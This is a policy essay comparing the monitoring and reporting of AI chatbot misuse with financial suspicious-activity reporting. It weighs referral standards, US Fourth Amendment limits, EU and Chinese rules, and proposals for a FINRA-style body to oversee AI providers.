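| What they were told | The model's reply | The model's reply, which the software may have changed or withheld |
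| Who can name them | The provider | The company |

The provider can report the text, the time, the user's code and the name of the company that developed the chat application. The police must then find someone at that company who can match the code to a person, possibly late at night. They would save hours if the provider's contracts required every developer of a public chat application to name an emergency contact and keep the list that connects codes to users.

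The provider could also ask the company directly, as a broker asks a foreign bank who placed a trade through an omnibus account. This works if the company is innocent, but if it is a front for the hackers, asking would warn them. The provider would do better to ask only when the suspicion clearly concerns one of the company's users, and to go straight to the authorities when it concerns the company itself.

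Some API traffic is also easy to misread. A company that moderates social media may send a model thousands of real threats a day and ask which ones to remove. Its traffic would look very violent, although nobody at the company has threatened anyone. Traffic from game studios and crime fiction publishers can be misread in the same way. A reviewer needs to see the standing instructions that the customer's software sends with each request, because these often show what the text is for. A referral should quote these instructions.

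A referral for hacking or fraud by the customer itself would look more like a STOR. It would name the account holder and any linked accounts, list the requests in time order, and say why the sequence is hard to explain innocently. The prompts may also contain information a STOR can't, such as the network address of an intended victim. Warning the victim may then do more good than the referral, since the victim can fix the vulnerability the same day. If the customer has a zero-retention contract, the provider may have only the request that triggered the alert.

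### Reasonable suspicion or imminent risk?

The financial standard and OpenAI's standard fail in different ways. Suppose a provider's reviewers see the following accounts in a year (the figures are invented, and the share of future attackers is surely far too high):

| What the conversation contains | Accounts | Future attackers |
|---|---|---|
| A target, a weapon and a time | 50 | 20 |
| Days of violent scenes, but no stated plan | 1,000 | 20 |
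| One violent remark | 20,000 | 10 |

A provider that strictly requires a credible and imminent risk refers only the 50 accounts in the top row. Of those accounts, 40% belong to attackers, but the provider misses 30 of the 50 attackers. A provider that refers on reasonable suspicion might also refer the second row, making 1,050 referrals in total. It would then miss only 10 attackers, but fewer than 4% of its referrals would concern an attacker. For each additional attacker, it would also refer 49 more innocent people.

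Under the earlier cost formula, a customer in the second row is worth referring if failing to report an attacker does at least 49 times as much harm as reporting an innocent person. Many people would accept that ratio when lives are at stake, but hardly anyone would for a stolen credit card, so a single standard for every kind of misuse can't be right.

The strict standard also biases reviewers against referral, which the table doesn't show. A reviewer can nearly always find something missing from a threat, such as a date, though an attacker who plans carefully may never mention one. The decision not to refer then looks sound until somebody gets hurt. The broad standard favors referral because almost any violent conversation "could" precede an attack. A nervous company can therefore justify reporting all of them, as banks do in Takáts's model when the fines are high.

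A broad standard is acceptable in finance partly because the regulator can check a report without harming the trader. An analyst at the FCA can compare a STOR with the regulator's own order data, and an innocent trader never hears about it. A referral from an AI company to the local police may send armed officers to someone's home. The broad standard would be much easier to defend for AI if the recipient began with checks that do no harm.

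Checking police records is one of them. Suppose a referral from the second row concerns a person with a 2% chance of being a future attacker, and that future attackers are 20 times as likely as other people in that row to have had firearms seized. If the records show a seizure, the chance rises to about 29%. If they don't, it falls slightly. The AI company can't run this check itself, which is a good reason for it to refer worrying but incomplete cases to the police. The check would also lead the police to visit people with a record more often on the same evidence, including people whose record is old or mistaken.

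### What AI referrals lack

AI companies already have a system much like the financial one for reporting child sexual abuse material. US law requires online services to report apparent cases to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). According to a child safety report from OpenAI, these submissions may include the material itself and details of the user and the victim, and NCMEC reviews them and sends them to the right police force. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day, compared with a little over two police referrals a day in the third quarter.

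The gap is partly due to how the two are counted, because OpenAI may file several reports about one user. But possessing the material is itself a crime, and software can recognize known images, so reviewers seldom have to guess what someone intends to do, as they usually must when a conversation is about violence or viruses.

There is no equivalent of NCMEC for such conversations. OpenAI sent the Brazilian case through the FBI, and Anthropic went to local police in Florida. A local officer can judge a threat against a neighbor but probably not a question about growing a virus. A national cybercrime unit has little use for a report of a domestic threat. A specialist recipient could sort the cases and notice when two providers report the same person, which neither provider would know.

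There is no standard form either. A useful form would have fields for the complete exchange, the standing instructions, the type of account, the IP address and what it identifies, the person or organization at risk, and the reviewer's reasons. It should also have space for innocent explanations the reviewer considered. The police could then compare a referral from OpenAI with one from Anthropic, and would easily see if the model's reply was missing.

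Feedback is the hardest gap to fill. If the police don't tell a provider what they found, the provider can't estimate how many of its referrals were right and may keep repeating the same mistake. Finance has the same problem, as most banks hear nothing more about most of their SARs. OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027, but Rijo points out that it hasn't committed to including any particular figures. Even a one-word answer from the police on each case (unfounded, known, useful or urgent) would be a large improvement.

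AI companies also lack the protection from lawsuits that banks get when they file a SAR. US law allows some disclosures in emergencies, but a company that refers a customer on weaker grounds takes a legal risk. It can also be sued for not referring a customer, as the lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge show. If the law gave immunity only for referrals, that second risk would remain, and a cautious company would report more people than it should. Immunity for any reasonable and properly recorded decision to refer or not refer a customer would be fairer. A company could prove that it had made such a decision by keeping records like those the STOR rules require when a firm decides not to report.

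### Canada's disclosure approach

In June 2026 the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which also covers chatbots. The bill would require chatbot companies to submit a safety plan to a new regulator, describing the criteria, "if any", that they use to decide when to notify the police about dangerous users. It wouldn't require them to notify the police, but they would have to report how many times they did, which forces they notified and in what circumstances. The public version would omit the circumstances and anything that could harm an investigation.

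The disclosure rule covers content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. That is much broader than OpenAI's test. A company could keep its narrow test but would have to explain it to the regulator, and the public could see how rarely it led to a referral. The bill doesn't require companies to report what happened after a referral, although regulations could add that requirement.

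Chatbots would also have to interrupt a conversation immediately when a user expresses an intention to cause death or serious injury, and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, describes this requirement as almost certainly a response to the shooting. The government could later add other measures for such situations by regulation, so a reporting duty might not require a new law.

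The bill would forbid a social media company from telling users that it has reported their posts to the police, as the STOR and SAR rules forbid telling customers about reports on their trades and payments. The chatbot provisions contain no such ban. The duties also fall on whoever operates the chatbot, so a business that builds one on another company's model may have to comply, although the model provider may be the one with the monitor.

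MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that the minister responsible defended the bill before a parliamentary committee in late November. DLA Piper expects it to take years for all the provisions to apply, even if Parliament passes them quickly.

### Should there be a SAR for AI?

An AI equivalent of the SAR would go further than the Canadian bill. The law would define the level of suspicion at which a provider must report a customer, set a deadline, name a central recipient, forbid the provider from telling the customer, and protect the provider from lawsuits. Egan and Heim's 2023 scheme for compute providers included some of these provisions.

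The Tumbler Ridge case is a strong argument for a legal duty to report. A company's managers decided privately, under the company's own test, whether to tell the police about a dangerous person, and nobody outside the company knew about the decision until after people had been killed. Other companies may use quite different tests. A common duty would also stop providers from attracting customers by promising never to report anyone.

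A central recipient could also connect evidence that companies hold separately, for instance when someone asks one company's model about a building and another's about explosives. Two weak reports about the same person may together be a good reason to investigate. Customers have more to fear from competing providers sharing their names with each other than from one agency that a court can supervise.

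The arguments against are also strong, starting with privacy. Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, warned before the bill appeared that regulating chatbots through online harms law would mean dismantling privacy safeguards. The government had added those safeguards after critics objected that an earlier proposal encouraged platforms to monitor users and report them quickly to the police. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy says the answer can't simply be to make companies monitor and report private conversations, and wants rules on how they design chatbots.

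These objections are stronger for prompts than for payments. A bank's SAR describes transfers, while an AI provider's report could contain a person's fantasies, illnesses and quarrels. Some people tell a chatbot about violent thoughts because they can't tell anyone else. If they expect a visit from the police, they may stop, and the chatbot couldn't calm them down or direct them to help. Nobody knows how many would stop, and the number could determine whether the duty saves lives on balance.

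Fining companies for every missed report would make the problem worse, for the reasons Takáts gives about banks. An article in The Epoch Times makes this criticism of the bill, arguing that unclear duties and penalties of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue will push AI companies to monitor and report too much. That overstates the danger, because the bill has no duty to report and lets companies defend themselves by showing they took reasonable care.

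AI providers would also have less crime to report than the comparison with banks implies. A SAR usually concerns a transaction that may itself be illegal, while most worrying prompts are legal. A determined person can also switch to an open-weight model that nobody monitors, so the reports would mostly concern people who were careless or hadn't made up their minds. Those reports could still be useful, since the known cases suggest that some dangerous people are careless. The Tumbler Ridge shooter, for example, described gun violence to ChatGPT for days under an account that OpenAI could identify.

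On balance, copying the SAR would be a mistake, but a much narrower reporting duty looks worthwhile. It should cover only planned killings, weapons that could kill many people, and attacks on systems such as hospitals and power grids. It should exclude fraud and model copying, because a ban, a warning to the victim or an ordinary complaint to the police is usually enough. A person should confirm each case before the provider reports it. The provider would then phone the authorities at once if the danger was within days, or send a written report within perhaps a week if the threat was slower.

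Such a duty wouldn't have to produce more reports than the authorities could read. If six large providers each sent five times as many reports each quarter as OpenAI sent in the third quarter of 2026, the total would be about 24,000 a year, or 66 a day. FinCEN receives 13,000 a day. A unit of a few dozen trained people could read every report, check it against police records before anyone visited the customer, and delete it after a fixed period if nothing came of it.

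## Legal limits on requiring providers to monitor and report

Even a narrow reporting duty would face a constitutional challenge in the United States. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government. Police generally need a warrant to search private papers, and a judge grants one only if there is good reason to expect evidence of a crime. The amendment doesn't restrict a company that reads customers' data for its own purposes, but it can apply when the government requires the company to read it. Banks must still monitor their customers because the Supreme Court gave bank records very little constitutional protection in the 1970s.

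### Why the state can make banks keep records

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, the foundation of US anti-money-laundering law, lets the Treasury require banks to record customers' identities, copy checks and report certain transactions. Under the early rules, banks had to copy checks over $100 and report cash transactions over $10,000. A bank, several of its customers and the American Civil Liberties Union were among those who sued, arguing that the Act turned banks into government agents that seized customers' records.

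In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court rejected this argument by six votes to three. The bank was a party to every transaction it had to record, and the government could get the records only through existing legal process, such as a subpoena (a formal demand for documents that is easier to obtain than a warrant). The Court also upheld the banks' duty to report large cash transactions. It didn't decide whether those reports violated customers' rights, because none of the customers who sued said they had made such a transaction.

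Justices Powell and Blackmun, two of the six in the majority, said in a separate opinion by Powell that a significant extension of the reporting rules would raise difficult constitutional questions, because payments can reveal a person's activities, associations and beliefs. Suspicious activity reports did not exist until the 1990s, so the case concerned reports triggered by the amount of money involved, not by a bank's suspicions.

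Two years later, in *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that customers have no legitimate expectation of privacy in their bank records. Treasury agents investigating an illegal whiskey distillery in Georgia had used subpoenas to get Mitch Miller's checks and deposit slips from two banks. The Court reasoned that checks are "not confidential communications" and that a customer who gives information to a bank takes the risk that the bank will pass it on. This reasoning is known as the third-party doctrine.

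The Court added that Miller would have lost even if the banks had acted solely as government agents. That remark helps explain why the state can order banks to monitor transactions for suspicious payments. If customers have no constitutional interest in the records, it doesn't matter who searches them or who ordered the search. A customer's order to a broker is also an instruction to carry out a transaction, so the same reasoning probably covers trade surveillance. Whether the state can require AI providers to monitor prompts depends largely on whether this reasoning covers prompts too.

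### Are prompts more like checks or emails?

In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the government needs a warrant to make an email company hand over a customer's messages. It reasoned that Miller's bank had received the checks for its own use, while an email company only carries messages between other people. An AI provider falls between the two, because its model processes the prompt and generates a response. The court also suggested that customers might lose their protection if a company announced that it would audit and monitor their messages. Many AI providers include similar notices in their terms of use.

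The Supreme Court limited the third-party doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), a case about phone companies' records of where a customer's phone had been. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (De Mello Barreto, 2025) applies three factors from that decision to AI: how revealing the data are, how much they cover, and whether people can avoid creating them. Prompts can expose intimate thoughts directly, and very many people write them. De Mello Barreto considers the third factor the weakest argument for protecting prompts, because users choose to type each one.

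The Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling in *Chatrie v. United States* makes that weakness less important. Police investigating a robbery in Virginia had obtained Google's location data for phones within 150 meters of a credit union. The government argued that users had chosen to turn on Google's Location History service. Justice Kagan, writing for five justices, replied that nearly everything people do on a smartphone requires such a choice, and that they don't give up their privacy by using it in ordinary ways. The Court held that obtaining even two hours of this data was a search. It compared the location records to emails, documents and photographs, which users regard as their own even though Google stores them.

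A saved chat history fits that description well, since users reread it and continue old conversations. Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, note that *Chatrie* never mentions AI but weakens the argument that typing a prompt surrenders privacy. A critic on the privacy law blog TeachPrivacy objects that bank accounts were also essential to daily life when *Miller* was decided, which makes it hard to say how much of the earlier doctrine survives. Lower courts may also resist. Fallon, a litigation lawyer, points out that Pennsylvania's highest court had recently held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their Google searches. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), written shortly before *Chatrie*, found no federal decision on whether chatbot histories are private.

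A privacy claim is harder to make for API traffic than for consumer chat. Some API traffic isn't personal, such as a company's request for 10,000 product descriptions. When someone types into a support chatbot, the text may pass through the developer, the model provider and several outside tools. A panel organized by the law firm Perkins Coie warned that a court might find no reasonable expectation of privacy where so many companies may have access. Yet the same API can carry a patient's questions to a medical app. A monitoring law would cover both personal and impersonal traffic, and the provider often couldn't tell them apart before reading them.

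### A duty to report and a duty to search

Section 2258A of the US federal criminal code requires an online service with actual knowledge of child sexual abuse material to report it to NCMEC, the national clearinghouse. The section expressly excludes any duty to monitor users or scan their files. The D.C. Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court in Washington, described Google's process. Google voluntarily compares files with digital fingerprints of known material. Sometimes an employee or contractor checks a match before Google reports it, and sometimes the software sends the report automatically.

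The distinction between voluntary and compelled searches matters because of the private search doctrine, under which police may repeat a search that a private party has already made. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a delivery company opened a damaged package, found white powder and called federal agents. The agents could look inside without a warrant because doing so revealed nothing the employees hadn't already discovered. But if the government had made the employees open the package, the Fourth Amendment would have applied to the employees' search.

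In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), the Ninth Circuit applied this distinction to online services. Yahoo and Facebook had investigated Carsten Rosenow's accounts and reported evidence of child sexual exploitation. Rosenow argued that the reporting law had made them government agents. The court disagreed because the companies could have chosen not to search, writing that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the dissenting judge thought one of the companies had become a government agent.

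| Rule | Does the law compel the search? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The provider may monitor | No | Each provider decides how much to look |
| The provider must report what it finds | No | A provider may avoid looking |
| The provider must search and report | Yes | Courts may exclude the evidence |

Suppose a law ordered every AI provider to scan prompts for help with biological weapons and report suspects to the FBI. A monitor flags a customer, a reviewer reports the conversation, and the FBI uses it to get a warrant for the customer's home, where agents find laboratory equipment. The customer's lawyer could argue that the provider searched the prompts on the government's orders, without a warrant or any prior suspicion. If the judge agreed, the prosecution could lose the conversation and everything the agents found because of it. Courts might still admit the evidence in the first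 few cases, since they often do so when police gathered it while reasonably relying on a law not yet struck down, but later cases would not have that protection.

The Fourth Amendment could apply even if the monitoring were voluntary. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered rules that allowed but did not require railroads to test certain workers for drugs and alcohol. It held that the Amendment applied because the government had removed legal obstacles to the tests, shown that it wanted them and claimed a right to the results. A law that offered AI providers generous immunity for scanning and gave the police access to the results might likewise make the providers government agents.

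The Court nevertheless allowed the railroad tests without warrants, because their purpose was safety rather than prosecution. The government could defend mandatory AI monitoring on the same ground if the monitoring were mainly meant to block dangerous answers. But in 2001 the Court rejected a public hospital's program of testing pregnant patients for cocaine and giving the results to the police. Sending every confirmed alert to the FBI would make AI monitoring more closely resemble the hospital's program.

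### What a reporting duty leaves unsolved

A duty to report avoids most of this risk, but the police still need a warrant, or an exception to the warrant requirement, to read more of a user's data than the company did. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, explains that appeals courts disagree about how this limit applies when software finds a match and no employee opens the file. The Ninth Circuit held in 2021 that an officer needed a warrant to open images that Google's software had matched but no employee had viewed.

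A monitor's score makes the same problem worse. A match with a known image is fairly good evidence of what a file contains, but most alerts about rare kinds of misuse are likely to be false. An officer who opened an unread conversation would learn almost everything about it by reading it, not from the alert. A reviewer should therefore read the flagged exchange before the provider reports it, and the police should get a warrant for any other conversations.

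Legislators also have to be careful about what they require a report to contain. In a case about a file Microsoft found, the Ninth Circuit (2023) stressed that Microsoft had to make a report but didn't have to search for the file or include it. A similar law for AI could require a provider to report that it has found a planned attack and to name the account. Requiring the provider to attach the whole conversation would be riskier, because the government would be compelling it to hand over possibly private papers without a warrant. The police would find the whole conversation useful, but it is safer to let the provider choose whether to attach it.

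De Mello Barreto warns that a duty to report may discourage companies from looking. For the largest online services, the fine for knowingly and willfully failing to report child sexual abuse material can reach $850,000 for a first offense, but a company that never finds any has nothing to report. An unread alert probably doesn't count as actual knowledge, so an AI provider could reduce its legal risk by reviewing fewer alerts. Companies can also design services they can't monitor. Meta can't detect this material in encrypted WhatsApp messages the way it can on public Facebook pages, and AI companies could similarly move models onto customers' own devices.

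OpenAI's many reports to NCMEC show that a reporting duty doesn't always discourage providers from monitoring. Large companies have other reasons to monitor, including their reputations and the risk of lawsuits. The incentive to avoid monitoring is likely to be stronger for a small API provider whose customers chose it for its privacy, especially if the law covers ambiguous conversations that take hours to review.

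### What a provider may read and disclose

US communications law restricts disclosure more than reading. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 doesn't stop a provider from looking at messages stored on its own service. The wider law it belongs to also has exceptions for consent, ordinary business and protecting the provider's rights or property. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that the Act covers AI companies and that both prompts and responses count as the contents of communications. If so, it sets these rules for voluntary disclosure:

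| Information | Recipient | When the provider may disclose it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and responses | US police | With consent, in an emergency, to protect its rights or property, or if it came across evidence of a crime inadvertently |
| Prompts and responses | Another AI company | With consent, or to protect its rights or property |
| Account data, such as internet addresses | US police | With consent, in an emergency, or to protect its rights or property |
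| Account data, such as internet addresses | Another AI company | Generally allowed |

The emergency exception applies only if the provider believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury to someone requires disclosure without delay. The threat to "shoot up" a Florida sheriff's office easily meets this standard. Days of violent scenes with no stated plan are a doubtful case, and a person slowly learning to grow a virus probably doesn't meet it. Fraud and model copying don't qualify. The exception for inadvertent discoveries hardly covers a provider that deliberately searches for misuse.

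The Act also defines a governmental entity as a US federal, state or local one, which may be one reason OpenAI reported the Brazilian farmer through the FBI. For slower threats, a provider must rely mainly on consent in its terms of use. De Mello Barreto notes that people often question whether this consent is legally sufficient. With API traffic, the developer may be the one who agreed to the terms, and the end user may never have seen them.

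A new reporting duty should therefore come with its own exception to the Act, as the duty to report child sexual abuse material does. Without one, a provider that found a slow-moving weapons project could be required to report the customer but forbidden by the Act to disclose the prompts.

The police can also demand prompts with a warrant. In September 2025, federal investigators got a warrant ordering OpenAI to identify a user who had asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. An unidentified suspect had told an undercover agent about entering that prompt. Pfefferkorn worries that such warrants could expand to cover everyone who typed a certain phrase. OpenAI requires a warrant or its equivalent before disclosing what users wrote, while xAI's policy also mentions subpoenas and court orders.

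### De Mello Barreto's proposal

De Mello Barreto suggests two models for regulation. One is a reporting duty like section 2258A, and the other is a recordkeeping duty like the Bank Secrecy Act's, limited to high-risk activity and with access only through legal process. Because *Carpenter* may give prompts more protection than bank records, de Mello Barreto adds safeguards that a monitoring law could include:

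- Automated systems would scan only for predefined signs of catastrophic misuse, such as attempts to build biological weapons or hack critical infrastructure.
- Providers could not send the government conversations in bulk that the system hadn't flagged.
- Providers would delete the collected data after a set period unless a warrant preserved it.
- Police could use the data only to prevent catastrophic harm, even if it revealed other crimes.
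- Independent boards would check whether the monitoring was expanding.
- Users could sue if someone improperly accessed or shared their data.

These rules would make the monitoring less intrusive, which could help persuade a court that the search was reasonable. It would still be a government search, because the law would order providers to search everyone's prompts. The government might compare the scan to a drug-sniffing dog, which the Supreme Court allows at traffic stops because the dog reveals only illegal drugs. The comparison fails when a monitor flags legal questions from vaccine researchers and novelists.

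Civil-liberties groups could also object that narrow surveillance laws tend to expand. The Bank Secrecy Act offers some support for this, because its reporting threshold was $10,000 in both 1974 and fiscal 2025, although $10,000 in the early 1970s was worth more than $75,000 in today's money. Banks therefore report much smaller transactions, in real terms, than those the Supreme Court considered, even though no one voted to widen the law. An oversight board can publicize this kind of expansion, but it can reverse it only if it has the power to narrow the list of dangerous topics.

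The right to sue would help only people who learned that someone had misused their data. Secrecy makes suspicion hard to contest in transaction monitoring and would be a problem here too. Pavlidis and colleagues add that software can in effect decide a case before a human reviews it. The right to sue would be much more useful if the law required the government to notify a reported customer once an investigation ends, or after a year if no court has extended the secrecy.

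The limits also have a drawback. The Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations were not about biological weapons or critical infrastructure, so the proposed scan would not have looked for them. If a reviewer came across a planned murder while checking an alert about a virus, a strict ban on other uses could keep the police from acting on it. The ban should therefore leave the existing emergency exception in place.

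A recordkeeping duty would also prevent companies from protecting customers by keeping less data. Since July 2025, Google has stored Location History on users' devices and says it can no longer answer warrants like the one in *Chatrie*. An AI provider can similarly protect customers by offering zero-retention contracts. A broad duty to keep prompts would outlaw those contracts, but a duty to keep only records of confirmed misuse would affect few honest customers.

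Of the measures de Mello Barreto discusses, the reporting duty is the most likely to survive a court challenge. Several of the safeguards would improve that duty, particularly deletion, limits on use and a right to sue. Mandatory scanning carries much more legal risk, and it isn't needed to make a provider report what its existing monitors find.

### The EU and China

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for any processing of personal data, including reading it to detect misuse. The company can rely on a legitimate interest if customers' rights don't outweigh it, or on a legal obligation if a statute requires the monitoring. The regulation's preamble recognizes reporting possible crimes to the authorities in individual cases as a legitimate interest. The provider must still collect no more data than it needs, and stricter rules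 apply to data about health, religion or politics, all of which people put in prompts.

When a European business sends its users' text to a model through an API, the AI provider is often only a processor, which must follow the business's instructions. A provider that decides on its own to search that text for misuse must take on the full responsibilities of a controller, the party that decides why and how to use the data. The contract should settle the provider's role before monitoring produces any alerts.

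The EU's Digital Services Act closely resembles US law in requiring providers to report but not to search. It forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what online intermediaries transmit or store. It also requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly when they become aware of information that makes them suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. This reporting duty covers a planned shooting, whereas section 2258A covers only crimes against children. It is unclear how far the Act applies to a company that only provides a model over an API.

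In 2014 the EU's highest court also struck down a directive that made phone and internet companies keep data about everyone's communications for at least six months. The directive didn't cover what people said or wrote, so a law requiring AI providers to keep all prompts would be more intrusive.

China imposes a much wider duty. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers a user engaging in illegal activity must take measures such as warning the user, restricting functions or suspending service. It must also keep records and report to the authorities. The Measures expressly cover services offered through APIs.

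Like section 2258A, Article 14 applies once the provider discovers illegal activity. But it covers illegal activity of every kind and has no clause freeing providers from a duty to search. Other articles make providers responsible for the content their services produce and prohibit content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system. The reporting duty can therefore cover political speech as well as hacking and fraud, and a provider that didn't monitor would have trouble meeting its content obligations. The Measures also forbid providers to unlawfully keep identifiable prompts or pass them to others, but this gives users little protection when Article 14 requires a report. The Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, so a Chinese company that sells API access only abroad has no duty under Article 14 to report its foreign customers, though other Chinese laws may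 still apply.

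## Who supervises the provider's monitoring

A provider can monitor its customers lawfully and still do it badly. A detection rule may never receive the data it needs, reviewers may dismiss real cases, or a manager may raise an alert threshold to save money. In US securities markets, several outside bodies look for such failures. AI providers face almost no such outside checks, though in 2026 Google, the head of its AI laboratory and the US Treasury secretary all took up the idea of copying FINRA.

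### Brokers, FINRA and the SEC

US trade surveillance has three layers. Brokers monitor their customers. FINRA and the exchanges examine the brokers and also watch the market themselves, so they can catch abuse that a broker missed. The SEC supervises FINRA and the exchanges, and it can investigate a broker or trader directly. All three layers were involved in Cerisano's case.

FINRA and the exchanges are self-regulatory organizations (SROs), private bodies that write and enforce rules under government supervision. Mark Thomas, then a Harvard law student, describes how this works in a 2026 Lawfare article, *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. A brokerage firm has to join FINRA to trade securities. Industry fees pay for FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's. FINRA can fine a firm, order it to compensate customers, suspend it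 or bar it permanently. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

The SEC also controls FINRA's rules. Minor changes take effect at once, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Major changes need its approval first, which often takes a few months. The SEC can also rewrite a rule on its own initiative.

### JPMorgan's missing orders

Three other regulators penalized JPMorgan in 2024 for gaps in its trade surveillance. In March, the Federal Reserve fined it about $98 million, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined its main bank $250 million. The OCC found that the bank had failed to monitor billions of instances of trading activity on at least 30 venues. In May, the futures regulator imposed the $200 million penalty mentioned earlier, over billions of order messages from one exchange that never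 reached the surveillance system between 2014 and 2021. The bank had assumed that data straight from an exchange needed no checking.

JPMorgan said it had found the problem itself, and that its review of the missing data revealed no employee misconduct and no harm to clients or the market. The regulators fined it anyway because it had not been monitoring that data. This kind of fine avoids the problem in Takáts's model, where banks report everybody because they fear being fined for missing a criminal, because a bank can't protect itself from a fine for incomplete data by filing more reports.

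The case also shows that several layers of supervision can overlook a gap for years. The two March fines together came to about what JPMorgan earned in two and a half days of 2023, so it is doubtful that they would deter a large bank by themselves. Suppose a firm saves *S* a year by neglecting its surveillance, and has a probability *p* of being caught and paying a fine *F*. Neglect stops being profitable when

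*pF* > *S*.

If a firm saves $50 million by breaking a rule and has a 20% chance of being caught, the fine must exceed $250 million to deter it. Doubling the chance of detection halves the fine needed, which is a good reason to examine firms often.

### AI providers judge their own work

An AI provider writes its terms of use, builds the monitor that enforces them, reviews the alerts and decides which results to publish. The figures given earlier for OpenAI's biological weapons monitor and Anthropic's classifiers come from the companies themselves. If a monitor stopped working for three years, as the insider dealing rule with no news feed did, probably nobody outside the company would notice.

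Competition makes this worse. Thomas points out that Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models because its competitors had made no similar commitment, and that OpenAI shortened its pre-release testing. Providers face the same pressure over monitoring, because strict monitoring costs money and annoys some honest customers, who can switch to a more lenient provider. A minimum standard for every provider would remove part of the lenient provider's advantage.

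The closest thing to such a standard is an accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with the White House in September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, outside audits and a board committee to review compliance. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" but the White House announced no way of enforcing it.

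In early December, the companies agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and publish a timeline for technical controls by December 31, and to have minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

These audits may not cover misuse monitoring. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement describing controls to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways." Those controls concern the models' own behavior, not customers' misuse of them. Microsoft and Amazon, whose cloud platforms sell access to other companies' models, are not among the signatories.

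### The proposals for a FINRA for AI

Thomas proposed an SRO for AI in April 2026. In June, Google published a framework with a similar structure, which it calls a "FARO". In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published an essay proposing a standards body modeled on FINRA. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, which the White House chief of staff was reviewing.

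Thomas worked out the institutional details in a second article, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026). *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) summarizes Hassabis's essay.

| | Thomas, April | Thomas, July | Hassabis, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | AI companies above a size threshold | Companies with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ computing operations | Developers of frontier models, voluntary at first |
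| Board | One seat per company, plus independent directors | Elected industry governors and a majority of independent ones | Independent experts, open-source representatives and presumably AI companies |
| Funding | Fees from AI companies | A levy on companies that supply computing power | Leading AI companies |
| Supervisor | A new federal agency | A new body in the Commerce Department | The federal government |
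| Enforcement | Fines, suspension of a model, a ban on operating | Extra tests or stricter monitoring; the supervisor handles suspensions and large fines | Eventually, tests required for US release |
| Main task | Testing before release | Testing, plus audits from training to use | Testing before release |

Thomas dropped one board seat per company because elected governors would find it harder to pass rules that hurt only their rivals. He would build the supervisor from part of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office. CAISI has relevant expertise but unstable leadership. Kahn reports that its director resigned in July after about three months, and that the administration had already replaced its first choice for the job.

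The Bessent plan would put the new body under the SEC, which has supervised SROs since 1934. Thomas points out that the SEC can't evaluate models for cyber or biological threats. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) describes an independent regulator that would check models' safety with help from the industry. Google's framework would extend the rules to foreign models and, in the long run, have countries recognize each other's tests. According to Thomas, the proposals other than his own contain little about who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

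OpenAI said in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the standards body Hassabis proposed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Hassabis wanted it running before the end of the year, but the companies had not launched one by early December. Compulsory membership needs an act of Congress, and Duball reported in late September that Trump still opposed federal legislation. Thomas suggests that the president could meanwhile sponsor a voluntary version under the Defense Production Act, which would exempt the companies from antitrust liability. Thomas also suggests that the government could buy AI only from companies that follow the body's standards.

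The Long-Term Stock Exchange, an existing self-regulatory organization (SRO), has proposed another approach. Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026) reports that the exchange's proposals would require an annual independent examination of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, with public reporting. The exchange can impose such rules only on companies that list there, and a company that objects can list elsewhere.

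### Testing models or watching customers?

Most of these proposals copy FINRA's structure but give the new body a different job. FINRA examines how brokers supervise trading and looks for abuse in the market, but it doesn't test shares before investors can buy them. The body Hassabis proposes would test models, initially those that companies submit at least 30 days before release. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, reports that it could also slow the industry down if necessary. This is closer to how the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

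Thomas's July article is the main exception. The examiners he proposes would audit a developer's practices from the selection of training data to "post-deployment monitoring", and could order stricter monitoring for repeat offenders. He doesn't say whether this monitoring includes searching customers' requests for misuse or only watching how the model behaves.

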